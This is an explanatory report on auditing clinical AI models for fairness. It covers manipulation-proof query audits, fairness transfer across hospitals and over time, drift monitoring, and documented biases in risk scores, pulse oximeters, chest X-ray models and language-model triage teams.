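An audit measures one version of a model on one set of people. The developer may later change the model, the hospital's patients may change, or another hospital with different patients may adopt the model. Suppose an auditor finds equal true positive rates at the hospital, using enough patients to make sampling error negligible. That result applies to the model's next version, or to the patients it will see in five years, only if further conditions hold.

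### Auditing by queries

Outside auditors can often only submit records, called queries, to a model and observe its decisions. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, studied how many queries an auditor needs to estimate a model's demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups' flag rates. An *accurate* estimate is within a chosen margin of the audited model's real gap. A *manipulation-proof* estimate is also within that margin for any later model that gives the same answers to the same queries. An auditor with a manipulation-proof estimate can check a new version just by repeating the queries.

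Random sampling gives accurate estimates with few queries, but the estimates may not be manipulation-proof. Suppose a model never flags anyone in group B and might flag any of the 1,000 people in group A. An auditor queries 500 of them at random and the model flags 150, so the estimated gap is 30 percentage points. A later model could give the same 500 answers and flag none of the other 500 people, or all of them, so its gap could be anywhere from 15 to 65 points. To guarantee a margin of five points for every such model, the auditor would have to query 900 of the 1,000 people, or 9,000 if the group had 10,000. Estimating the audited model's gap within the same margin at 95% confidence takes no more than about 320 queries, however large the group is.

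An auditor who knows what type of model the company uses may need fewer queries. Suppose the auditor knows that a hospital flags everyone above some cutoff on a single blood test, and that there are 1,024 possible cutoffs. Each query can halve the number of cutoffs that remain possible, so ten queries are enough to find the right one. Any later model of this type that gives the same ten answers has the same cutoff, and so flags the same people. For more complicated models, Yan and Zhang describe a strategy that needs the fewest queries in the worst case of any strategy that does not use randomness. They also prove that computing it is impractical in general, and offer a faster approximation.

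### Flexible models

Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, proved that careful choice of queries stops helping when a model is flexible enough to fit any pattern of decisions. With such a model, the decision about one person reveals nothing about the decision for anyone else. All that matters is how many people the auditor queries in each group, so no strategy can beat random sampling. The parity gaps of later models that give the same answers cover a range of

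2 − (share of group A queried + share of group B queried)

Before any queries, the gap can be 100 points in either direction, so its range is 2. If each group has 500 people and the auditor queries 50 from each, the range falls to 1.8. If the model flags half of those queried in each group, a later model that gives the same answers for those people could favour either group by up to 90 points.

An auditor who worries about a gap in one particular direction can do slightly better, and Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026) calculated how much in *Fairness Auditing*. Suppose again that there are 500 people per group and that the audited model flags half of each group, so its gap is zero. The largest possible gap in favour of group A would come from a model that flags everyone in group A and nobody in group B. That model would disagree with the audited model about 500 people, the 250 in group A whom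 the audited model did not flag and the 250 in group B whom it did. If the auditor queries 100 of those 500, a later model has to agree with the audited model about those 100, and each agreement reduces the largest possible gap by 1/500. The gap can therefore still reach (500 − 100)/500 = 0.8, or 80 points. With 400 queries it can reach 20 points, and the auditor must query all 500 to rule out a gap in favour of group A.

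Such a sample would also be useless for estimating the present gap, because it contains only unflagged people from group A and flagged people from group B. If the auditor must query equal numbers from each group and estimate the present gap to within five points, the bound for 100 queries rises from 80 points to about 90.

These figures show the worst case that the audit answers leave possible, not how likely a company is to use such a model. A model with an 80-point gap would ignore illness and decide by group for everyone outside the audit, which would make it useless to a hospital. As Godinot and colleagues point out, a company also has to keep its model accurate.

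Many models are also less flexible than the theorem assumes. Godinot and colleagues tried 500 configurations of four common types of model on three datasets, with audits that covered 10% of the people. On the two larger datasets, with 6,172 and 22,268 people, the simplest types left very little room for the gap to change. The most flexible models left almost the full range of 2 on the largest dataset. On a dataset of only 395 students, the gap could be hard to constrain even for simple models. Verma and colleagues searched for the most biased logistic regressions and neural networks that agreed with an audit, and found smaller gaps than their bounds allow. Querying the model about people close to its decision boundary left less room for change than querying it about people chosen at random, especially for neural networks.

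### Tying the audit to the deployed model

Godinot and colleagues argue that regulators need more than query access. An auditor who has a copy of the model can run it on any number of records and compare later versions with it. Companies may resist because a copy would expose their trade secrets, and many queries can also reveal how a model works. In *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) therefore use queries that compare people from different groups, which let an auditor estimate the gaps between those groups without reconstructing the model. They prove that choosing a limited set of such comparisons to identify the model is computationally hard, but also find a trade-off between keeping a model confidential and auditing it reliably.

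A company can use cryptography to show that its model has not changed while keeping the model secret. A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The company could publish a short code computed from the audited model, which would not match any other model, and then prove that each decision came from the model with that code. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites zero-knowledge methods for three related tasks: proving that a company trained a decision tree fairly, auditing a model without seeing it or its data, and certifying fairness on the data a model receives in use. These methods typically need the company's active cooperation and may require a lot of computing. A proof that the model has not changed also does not show whether the patients have changed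 since the audit.

Their own method hides which cases the auditor is checking. The company provides decisions for a large set of cases, and the auditor reads some of them using *private information retrieval*, which lets someone look up database entries without the database's owner learning which ones. The auditor already knows the model's ordinary decisions for a few cases, for instance from the company's public service, and checks that the company's answers match them. If 10% of the company's answers differed from its ordinary decisions, checking 20 such cases would reveal a mismatch 88% of the time. If only 1% differed, the chance would be 18%. Hiding the audited cases in a larger set means a dishonest company would have to alter many more answers to affect the result.

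Most updates have innocent reasons, such as a business collecting more data and needing a more complex model. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, object that a manipulation-proof audit allows few such updates. The queries it needs nearly determine the whole model, so a developer who has to preserve every answer can hardly change the model. In their alternative, the developer tells the auditor which models it might adopt, and the auditor identifies those with the same parity gap as the audited model.

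For example, the hospital's present model flags 31% of group A and 17% of group B, a gap of 14 points. Suppose the hospital is considering three replacements, with gaps of 13.5, 14.5 and 22 points. With a tolerance of one point, the audit result would hold for the first two. Other measures, such as true positive rates, would need a separate check.

### From one hospital to another

A model can become less fair without changing if it is used on a new group of patients. In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) trained a model to recognise skin conditions from photographs, using 12,024 cases from clinics in two US states. They counted an answer as correct if the right condition was among the model's top three predictions. The largest difference in accuracy between age groups was 1.05 percentage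 points on 1,924 further cases from the same clinics, and 12.86 points on 1,843 cases from Colombia.

A model's fairness can change even between units of the same hospital. The same researchers trained a model on 17,641 patients from the general intensive care units of a Boston hospital to predict who would stay more than three days. They then tested it in the hospital's specialised heart units. The accuracy gap between women and men rose from 1 point to 2.7. The largest gap between age groups stayed at about 7 points, but the model went from performing relatively poorly for patients aged 45 to 64 to performing relatively well for them. An auditor who compared only the size of the age gap would have missed this shift.

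Schrouff and colleagues also give conditions that guarantee fairness will transfer. A demographic parity gap stays the same if each group's records have the same distribution at both hospitals. An auditor can check this without knowing who is sick. An equalized odds gap stays the same if, within each group, sick patients have similar records at both hospitals and healthy patients do too.

Suppose another hospital adopts the screening model, and the only difference is that 20% of its group A patients have the disease instead of 30%. The model still finds 80% of the sick patients in each group and wrongly flags 10% of the healthy ones, so it still satisfies equalized odds. But the other two audit results change. The model now flags 24% of group A (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8), which reduces the demographic parity gap from 14 points to 7, and the positive predictive value in group A falls from 77%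 to 67%.

None of the conditions held in the skin study. The Colombian patients were older and had a different mix of diagnoses, and their images differed from those of the other patients even when age, sex and diagnosis were the same.

These results cover two models. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, looked for a general pattern by training 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston and testing them on X-rays from elsewhere. The models covered four diagnostic tasks and four patient groupings (age, race, sex, and race and sex together). The main measure of unfairness was the difference between groups in how often a model missed an illness.

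Models that were more accurate in Boston also tended to be more accurate elsewhere, but fairness transferred less reliably. The correlation between fairness in Boston and fairness elsewhere was 0.98 for detecting fluid around the lungs with patients grouped by age. It was −0.50 for detecting a collapsed lung with patients grouped by race and sex, so models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. The correlation was negative in five of the 16 combinations of task and grouping, and positive but weak in three more. A hospital that picks the model that did best in another hospital's fairness audit could therefore end up with one of the less fair models for its own patients.

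One reason may be that models can infer age, sex and race from an X-ray and use them as shortcuts. A link between age and disease in one hospital's records may not exist in another's. Training methods that remove such shortcuts reduced the gaps in Boston with little loss of accuracy, but the benefit did not reliably carry over to new sites. Yang and colleagues found that the fairest models at those sites were often the ones whose internal calculations contained the least information about patients' demographics.

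Even when a model is tested at the new hospital, a single overall figure can hide a problem. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) divides a new hospital's patients into those who resemble the patients in the development data and those who do not. At all five hospitals tested, the model did markedly worse on the dissimilar patients, who made up a substantial share of patients at three of the hospitals. The study concerns accuracy, not fairness, but the same split could explain a gap between groups if one group contains more of the dissimilar patients.

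### Changes over time

A hospital's patients, treatments and record-keeping change over time. Early in the coronavirus pandemic, a model for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, produced 43% more alerts than before, which led to its temporary shutdown. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) mention this case in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, which examines whether slower changes affect some groups more than others. Using records of 1.74 million operations on US veterans, they trained three models on data from 2013 to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, then measured performance by race and sex every quarter from 2014 to 2023.

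The accuracy gap between women and men grew in all three models. The pneumonia model became less accurate for both Black and white patients, but its accuracy fell more for Black patients. An audit in 2014 would not have shown either trend.

Davis and colleagues also tested a system that adjusted each model whenever its calibration across all patients worsened. The adjustments returned the accuracy gap between women and men almost to its original size in the readmission model, slowed its growth in the mortality model and had no clear effect on it in the pneumonia model. They made the pneumonia model more accurate for both Black and white patients but did not close the gap between them.

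In one case, the gap between men and women narrowed because the pneumonia model's calibration deteriorated for men and stayed stable for women. The adjustments then helped men more than women, which left a larger gap in later years than if the model had not been adjusted. Men made up 91% of the cases, so a system that monitored only the overall figures was mostly monitoring the model's performance for men. A hospital that tracked only the gap would have counted worsening predictions for men as progress, so it should also track each group's results.

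### Monitoring and false alarms

A hospital can check for such changes by calculating a gap for each new batch of patients. As with any repeated test, if a single bad batch were enough to set off an alarm, there would be too many alarms.

Roy and colleagues tested a standard method, known as CUSUM, that adds up the evidence over time. It starts with a total of zero and updates it after each batch:

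new total = old total + (this batch's gap − the usual gap) − a small allowance

If the result is negative, the total goes back to zero. Suppose the usual gap is 20 points, the allowance is half a point and the alarm goes off at a total of 30. If the gap rises to 30 points and stays there, each batch adds 9.5 to the total, and the alarm goes off after the fourth batch, when the total reaches 38. With 1,200 patients per batch, the hospital will have used the less fair model on 4,800 people by then.

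The test used synthetic patients, so the researchers knew exactly when the model became less fair. They simulated 16 diseases three times each, and in every run they made the model miss more sick patients among the uninsured and those on Medicaid, the US public programme for people with low incomes. They set the alarm threshold at a multiple of the normal variation between batches.

| Alarm threshold | Changes detected (of 48) | Average delay when detected | False alarms |
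|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times normal variation | 41 | 1.5 batches | 59 |
| 6 times | 40 | 2.5 batches | 27 |
| 8 times | 38 | 2.9 batches | 11 |

A higher threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection and misses a few more real changes. The middle setting produced about one false alarm for every 21 batches in which nothing had changed.

At the middle setting, all 27 false alarms came from one of the three sets of simulated patients, and seven of the eight missed changes came from another. The sets followed the same rules and differed only by chance. In the set with most of the missed changes, the gap had varied more during the first few batches, which raised the alarm threshold. A threshold that works well at one hospital may therefore miss changes or raise constant false alarms at another. Roy and colleagues recommend that each hospital decide in advance how many false alarms it can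 accept, set the threshold using its own patients, and reset it when those patients change.

The hospital also needs to decide what to do when an alarm goes off. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* lists several questions that researchers and policymakers have yet to settle, including how to update a model that has become less fair and when to stop using it in the meantime. Pausing a screening model after a false alarm could harm patients if the model finds illnesses that doctors would otherwise miss.

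## What biases have been found in clinical models, and which tests find them?

Researchers have found biases in a score used to allocate extra care, in chest X-ray models, in language models that assess emergency patients, and in a device whose readings feed many other models. No single test would have exposed all of them. Each system would have passed at least one reasonable test, often because the test relied on the thing that was wrong, such as the outcome the model predicted or a measurement in the patient's record.

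### A score that predicted cost instead of illness

Many US health systems run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs. Places are expensive, so they use commercial risk scores to help decide who gets them. By industry estimates, such scores cover about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used scores, with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically selected patients for its programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

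The score used each patient's insurance claims from one year to predict the cost of their care the next year, and these cost predictions were roughly calibrated by race. Among patients with a median score, care in the following year cost an average of $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059.

The model was not calibrated for health. At the 97th percentile of its scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function than white patients with the same score.

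The bias arose from a gap between needing care and receiving it. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, lower trust in the health system and how doctors treat Black patients. Whatever the reasons, a model that predicts cost accurately will give Black patients lower scores than equally ill white patients. This is label bias if cost is used as the measure of need.

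Several common tests would have missed this bias. The model did not use race as an input, so a counterfactual swap test on race would have changed nothing. A comparison of flag rates would have made the score appear to favour Black patients, since about 4.5% of them were above the 97th percentile, compared with 2.8% of white patients. The usual accuracy check would also have missed the bias, because the industry judged such scores by how well they predicted cost. The bias showed up only when the researchers compared the scores with diagnoses and laboratory results.

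People often quote two figures from this work: the Black share of patients getting help would rise from 17.7% to 46.5%, and a fix reduced the bias by 84%. The first comes from a simulation of the patients above the 97th percentile. The researchers replaced white patients in that group with sicker Black patients from below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill, which raised the Black share of the group to 46.5%. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) presents this increase as the effect of replacing cost with a closer measure of need. But Obermeyer and colleagues tested that change separately, by training three new models on the hospital's data, and it had a smaller effect.

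| What the model predicts | Share of all costs in its top 3% of patients | Share of all active chronic conditions in its top 3% | Black share of its top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did reasonably well even on the outcomes it was not trained to predict, so a developer could have defended using any of the three. But the Black share of the highest-risk group was nearly twice as large with one model as with another.

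The 84% figure comes from the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients with the same scores. A version of the model that predicted a combination of health and cost reduced that excess to 7,758. The 84% is therefore the reduction in Black patients' excess illness at a given score, and doesn't measure how many more of them got a place.

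Human review did little to correct the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have raised it to 26.9%.

Ragnedda and Ruiu conclude that an audit can certify an unequal policy if it begins after an institution has chosen its objective. They want auditors to find out who chose the target, what alternatives they considered and why they thought the target represented the real goal. Asking why cost should represent need would have given an auditor a reason to look for health data.

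### An error in a measuring device

A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and uses light to estimate how much oxygen the blood carries. Hospitals use its readings to decide who needs extra oxygen, and the readings also go into the records that clinical models use. A blood sample from an artery gives a more accurate figure, so comparing the two shows how far off the device is.

At the University of Michigan Hospital, patients receiving extra oxygen between January and July 2020 often had their blood oxygen measured by both a pulse oximeter and a blood test within ten minutes. When the oximeter showed 92% to 96%, the true level was below 88% in 88 of 749 measurements from Black patients (11.7%) and 99 of 2,778 from white patients (3.6%). In intensive care units at 178 hospitals in 2014 and 2015, the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%. Doctors call low oxygen that the oximeter misses *occult hypoxaemia*.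 Racial and ethnic differences in oximeter accuracy are associated with higher rates of organ damage and death.

Suppose a model recommends extra oxygen for anyone whose oximeter reading is below 92%. At Michigan's rates, among 1,000 Black and 1,000 white patients with readings between 92% and 96%, it would miss about 117 Black and 36 white patients with dangerously low oxygen. The model would pass a swap test, because it treats a given reading the same way for everyone. It would also pass a subgroup evaluation if the hospital's records define low oxygen by the oximeter reading, because no missed cases would appear in either group. An auditor can find the error only with arterial samples, which hospitals mostly take from seriously ill patients.

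Correcting the error could make the model fail the swap test. A model trained to predict the arterial result might learn that a reading of 93% is less reassuring in a Black patient. It would then miss fewer Black patients with low oxygen, but changing the patient's race would change its recommendation. An auditor who treated every such change as bias would reject the safer model.

Race is also a crude substitute for skin tone, which affects how light passes through a finger. Measuring skin tone directly lets researchers look for differences within racial groups as well as between them. *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* measured it with a handheld instrument in 903 critically ill adults at 24 English intensive care units between 2022 and 2024. The study compared 11,018 readings from five fingertip oximeters, which the National Health Service had used to monitor COVID-19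 patients at home, with arterial blood samples. All five devices overestimated oxygen when the true level was low, an error that can hide illness.

### Missed illness on chest X-rays

In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained models on three large US collections of X-rays, separately and together. The combined set had 707,626 images from 129,819 patients. Each model could name diseases in an image or label it "no finding", meaning it showed no disease. The researchers calculated the *underdiagnosis rate*, the share of ill patients whom the model labelled "no finding". A hospital that used such a model to decide whom to see first would make these patients wait.

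In the one collection that recorded race and insurance, the underdiagnosis rate was higher for women, Black patients, Hispanic patients, patients under 20 and patients on Medicaid. The rate was often higher still for patients with more than one of these characteristics. The models missed illness more often in Hispanic women than in white women, and the highest rates were among under-20s who were also female, Black or on Medicaid. The smallest intersectional groups did not always have the highest rates, and the researchers left out groups with 15 members or fewer.

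These models missed illness most often in the same groups where they least often labelled healthy people as ill, so they leaned towards calling patients in these groups healthy. A model that was simply less accurate for some groups would tend to make more of both kinds of mistake for them. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that random error cannot explain the pattern.

A different measure gave a different picture. The researchers also calculated how many of the patients labelled "no finding" were actually ill. By that measure, women did better than men and younger patients did better than older ones. A hypothetical example shows how both results can hold:

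| | Younger patients | Older patients |
|---|---|---|
| Ill | 200 of 1,000 | 700 of 1,000 |
| Ill but labelled "no finding" | 80 | 140 |
| Healthy and labelled "no finding" | 720 | 240 |
| Share of ill patients missed | 40% | 20% |
| Share of "no finding" labels that are wrong | 10% | 37% |

An ill younger patient is twice as likely to be missed as an ill older one, but a "no finding" label is much more reliable for younger patients because fewer of them are ill. An auditor who checked only the label's reliability would have concluded that the models served younger patients better, even though they missed illness in those patients more often. A single accuracy figure for all patients would have shown no disparity, and publishing only that figure was standard practice for such models. Auditors could not run a swap test on race because the models received only images.

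The results did not hold in the collection from the National Institutes of Health, a US research agency, where the underdiagnosis rate was highest for men and for patients over 80. Only 37 test images of patients over 80 had a "no finding" label, and the agency's hospital admits only patients with illnesses its researchers are studying.

The labels may also be less accurate for some groups than for others. Software produced them from radiologists' reports, and nobody had checked whether it worked equally well for all groups. The radiologists themselves may have missed more illness in some groups. If so, the true gaps could be larger than the measured ones, as with the undiagnosed patients in the hospital's group B.

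Later models do not need disease labels for training. One of them, CheXzero, learned from X-rays paired with the text of their reports. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared it with three radiologists on 666 images from Stanford. For three conditions, the model performed about as well as the radiologists or better overall, but the rate at which it missed illness differed more between groups than theirs did. One of the largest gaps was between white men and Black women.

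Radiologists looking at the same images did not have similar gaps between groups, so the difficulty of seeing some diseases in some groups does not fully explain CheXzero's gaps. Like the X-ray models trained in Boston, CheXzero could infer patients' age, sex and race from the images, while the radiologists could barely guess race. This does not prove that CheXzero used these characteristics as shortcuts.

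Yang, Liu and colleagues also tested the model on a Spanish collection with many more types of finding. The gap between women and men was more than five percentage points for 31 of 48 findings, and the gap between patients over 80 and those aged 18 to 40 was more than 20 points for 45 of them. Some of these figures are based on few cases. The largest gap between the sexes, 24 points, was for a finding with 102 cases, and a 100-point gap between the age groups was for a finding with 163 cases across all ages.

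### Looking for shortcuts before training

Some biases come from details unrelated to the patient's body. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* describes a skin-cancer model that learned to associate doctors' pen marks with malignant growths and produced 40% more false positives on images with such marks. Another set of training images came from a cancer clinic and a general skin clinic, which used different cameras. The cancer clinic often included a ruler in its pictures to track a growth's size, so a model could learn to treat rulers and camera quality as signs of cancer. It would then do worse for patients whose images had neither, such as people who photograph their skin with a phone.

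Researchers from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration developed a test called G-AUDIT that looks for such problems in the data before anyone trains a model. It searches for attributes that are related to the diagnosis and that a model could detect. In one set of medical images, the riskiest attributes were the image's height, width and year of capture. In a set of health records, the doctor's specialty was riskier than the patient's race or sex for several tasks. An auditor who focused on race and sex might not have thought to check these other attributes.

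G-AUDIT flags what a model could learn, so a developer still has to test what the finished model does. It would also have been of limited use for the care-management score, where the problem was the target the model was trained to predict.

### Language models and swapped descriptions

Swap tests are easy to run on language models because the models take written descriptions as input. A team led by Mahmud Omar at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), the team presented each case with 32 patient backgrounds, kept the clinical details the same and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations.

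The models sometimes changed their advice on how urgently to see a patient, which tests to run, what treatment to give and whether to assess the patient's mental health. They recommended CT and MRI scans more often for patients described as having high incomes, and more often recommended no further tests for those with low incomes. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* adds that the models directed patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ towards urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment more often than patients in the reference group. They recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ patients as for others. All nine models showed these patterns, and neither clinical reasoning nor medical guidelines supported the differences.

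With so many recommendations, the size of a difference matters more than its statistical significance. All the recommendations come from the same 1,000 cases, which may differ from those at another hospital.

*Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese language models and found differences by sex, ethnicity, income and insurance. Qwen recommended transfer more often for uninsured patients and rated women as needing less pain medication. Baichuan was more likely than the other two to leave out ethnic minorities when it wrote practice cases for medical students. A swap test on patient records would not detect this omission, because the model writes these cases itself and there is no patient record to alter. To detect it, an auditor has to generate many cases and count how often each group appears.

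### Teams of language models

Developers now combine several copies of a language model into teams that discuss a case before deciding, hoping that the discussion will correct individual mistakes. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, tested whether it also corrects bias. They used 120 real emergency cases from a US hospital database and wrote versions that differed only in the patient's race. Each team had five copies of one model, called agents, which worked as follows:

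1. Each agent assessed the patient independently, including a triage level from 1 (most urgent) to 5.
2. The agents read some of the others' answers and revised their own, twice.
3. A final step combined the five answers into one decision.

The researchers tried five models and four team designs. In one design, every agent read all the others' answers. In the other three, the agents exchanged answers around a ring, along a chain or through a central agent. The researchers ran each of the 20 combinations three times on every case.

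Before any discussion, changing the patient's race from white to Black altered the triage level in 6% to 11% of readings. Some of these changes would have happened anyway because the models' answers vary from run to run, but chance should raise the level about as often as it lowers it. The table shows the results from 1,440 comparisons per model.

| Model | Triage changed | More urgent for the Black version | More urgent for the white version |
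|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 10.6% | 127 | 26 |
| MedGemma | 8.1% | 93 | 24 |
| Llama | 7.6% | 99 | 11 |
| Qwen3 | 7.3% | 80 | 25 |
| Phi-4 | 6.2% | 63 | 26 |

Changes towards more urgent care for Black patients outnumber changes towards less urgent care by 2.6% to 7.0% of the comparisons.

Discussion did not remove the gap. In all 20 combinations, the teams' final decisions were more urgent on average for Black patients, by about 0.02 to 0.07 triage levels. These gaps are small, equal to a net shift of one level in about 7 to 25 of the 360 pairs of decisions made in each combination. Wang and colleagues report no confidence intervals, and the smallest gaps could easily be due to chance. All 20 combinations also used the same 120 cases, so their agreement is weaker evidence than 20 separate experiments would be. But the pattern is hard to attribute to run-to-run variation, because the gap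 had the same direction in 57 of the 60 runs and was zero in the other three.

Several other checks would have missed the gap. The researchers knew the correct triage level for 60 cases, and the models' average error on these was nearly the same for both races, so an auditor who compared accuracy by group would probably have passed every team. Accuracy may still have differed by race. The differences in average error were up to about 0.03 levels, which is not much smaller than the gaps in triage, and 60 cases are too few to measure such differences precisely.

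Reading the agents' explanations would not have helped detect bias either. In another experiment with two of the models, the final triage level differed between versions in 62 of 720 pairs of runs. The agents wrote 1,983 explanations in those runs, and none mentioned race.

Testing the individual models would have revealed the racial gap, but not how large it would be in a team. The team design with the largest gap differed between models, and for every model there was at least one design in which discussion did not narrow the gap. A certificate for a single model therefore does not cover a team built from it. An auditor has to run the whole team on each version of the case and compare the final decisions.

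Wang and colleagues also tried to reduce the gaps. Adding a fairness instruction to the final step, or removing every mention of race from its input, changed the gaps by at most about 0.02 triage levels. By that stage, race had already affected the agents' triage levels. Instructing every agent to correct its own bias widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations.

Removing race from the case before any agent read it eliminated the gap, since both versions were then identical, and accuracy hardly changed. The researchers prefer to give the agents in a team different versions of the patient. The team then makes only one final decision per case, so final decisions can't be compared across versions. Instead, they measured the gap between agents who saw a Black patient and those who saw a white one. It shrank by 67% to 94% when every agent could read all the others' answers, but grew in three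 of the five models when the agents worked in a chain.

### Is more urgent care a harm?

Being seen sooner usually helps a patient, and some people might welcome a model that gives Black patients higher priority after a long history of worse care. The models also tended to underestimate urgency, so raising a patient's priority often moved it closer to the correct level. In four of the five models, the average error was slightly smaller for the version with a Black patient.

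One model assigned too urgent a triage level 14 times for the Black version of a case and twice for the white version. Wang and colleagues still consider this a harm because the same symptoms lead to different care depending on a label. Unnecessary urgency also leads to needless tests and admissions, and it takes up staff whom other patients need.

The strongest reason for concern may be that emergency patients wait in a queue ordered by urgency. If the models generally underestimate urgency but correct for this more often when the patient is Black, a white patient with the same symptoms waits longer than they should. The harm comes from not correcting the white patient's urgency, so a hospital could close the gap by raising that patient's priority. Lowering the Black patient's priority would also close the gap and pass the same swap test, but it would leave both patients waiting too long.

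A difference might also be justified if the same record meant different things for different patients, as an oximeter reading can. But the agents gave no such reason, and a correction for faulty readings should appear only in cases where oxygen levels matter. An auditor could check for such a correction by running the swap test separately on cases with and without borderline oxygen readings.

### How often researchers test for differences between groups

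Few studies appear to run any of these tests. Gao and colleagues cite a systematic review of models that use health records to identify patients with a condition. Only 5% of the studies in that review had assessed fairness. A second review, of models that predict outcomes from health records, found that most studies measured overall performance without looking for bias. Other reviews of clinical models found that researchers checked for bias inconsistently, partly because medical researchers and machine-learning researchers know little of each other's fields.

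The 5% figure covers only published research on one kind of model, so it may not hold for all the models that hospitals use. A company may test its product without publishing the results, as the maker of the care-management score could have done.

Missing data explains part of the neglect. Only one of the three X-ray collections that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues used gave patients' race, and only for those who had been in intensive care, which left out about 100,000 images. Gao and colleagues note that the public image collections researchers use to test skin-disease models contain no biopsy-confirmed cancers on dark skin. Researchers who rely on those collections cannot calculate how often a model misses such a cancer.

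## What does a difference between patient groups show?

When a model misses more illness in one patient group than in another, the gap may come from a fault in the model, a difference in the groups' health, or a difference in the quality of their records. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) worked out which gaps an auditor should expect even from a model that predicts as well as possible.

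### The best possible model

The best possible model's score is the actual share of sick people among patients with the same record, so the score depends on what the record contains. The record includes the patient's group if the model is group-aware, but not if it is group-blind.

In one of Pfohl and colleagues' simulations, a disease affects 50% of group A and 10% of group B, which are the same size. In both groups, test results follow a bell curve with an average of 1 for sick patients and −1 for healthy ones, each with a standard deviation of 1. With a threshold of one half, the two best possible models would perform as follows.

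| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Group-blind: sick patients found | 72% | 72% |
| Group-blind: healthy patients flagged | 8% | 8% |
| Group-blind: all patients misclassified | 18% | 10% |
| Group-aware: sick patients found | 84% | 46% |
| Group-aware: healthy patients flagged | 16% | 2% |
| Group-aware: all patients misclassified | 16% | 7% |

The group-blind model satisfies equalized odds but makes more mistakes in both groups than the group-aware model. Its score of 0.5 corresponds to a 70% risk in group A and 21% in group B. The group-aware model flags patients in group A on weaker evidence because the disease is more common in that group. An auditor who required equal true positive rates would pass the group-blind model and reject the group-aware one, despite its greater accuracy.

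A sick patient in group B might still prefer the group-blind model, which is more likely to find the disease. But if missing a case is worse than a false alarm, the hospital can lower the threshold and keep the more accurate predictions.

For every pattern of differences between groups that Pfohl and colleagues examined, even the best possible model could perform better for some groups than for others. They assume that accurate prediction for every group serves fairness. They consider this reasonable when patients at higher risk benefit more from treatment and there is enough treatment for everyone who needs it.

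### Four ways groups can differ

Groups may differ in their risk factors, a pattern called *covariate shift*. Suppose high blood pressure is more common in group A, but people with the same recorded risk factors have the same chance of a stroke in both groups. The best model doesn't need group membership as an input, but its error rates will usually still differ between groups because one group contains more people near the threshold. The informative comparison is between people with the same risk factors.

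In *outcome shift*, the groups have the same recorded risk factors but different risks. For example, people in both groups might have similar ages and smoking habits, but many in group A once worked with asbestos and nobody recorded it. A group-blind model would underestimate the risk of lung disease in group A and overestimate it in group B. Comparing the two groups' disease rates among people with the same age and smoking habits would reveal that something is missing from the records. Comparing the rates among people with the same score would show whether the model accounts for it.

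In *label shift*, a disease is more common in one group but looks the same in everyone who has it, as in the simulation above. An infection that spreads in crowded housing might follow this pattern. A group-blind model should then have the same true and false positive rates in both groups, however accurate it is. If the rates differ, the disease must look different in the two groups. For a group-aware model, unequal rates are normal, so the auditor should compare the two groups' outcomes at the same score.

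*Presentation shift* is the reverse: a disease is equally common in both groups but looks different. Suppose women and men have equally many heart attacks, but women's heart attacks cause chest pain less often. A model that relies on chest pain will miss more women. Even the best model that takes sex into account may miss more women if their other symptoms are hard to tell from those of milder conditions. Comparing outcomes for women and men with the same score shows whether the model weights each sex's symptoms correctly, but not whether a better test would have found more of the women.

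Real groups often differ in several of these ways at once. When they do, comparing the groups at equal scores is still informative for a group-aware model, but the other comparisons generally do not explain the gap.

### Comparing like with like

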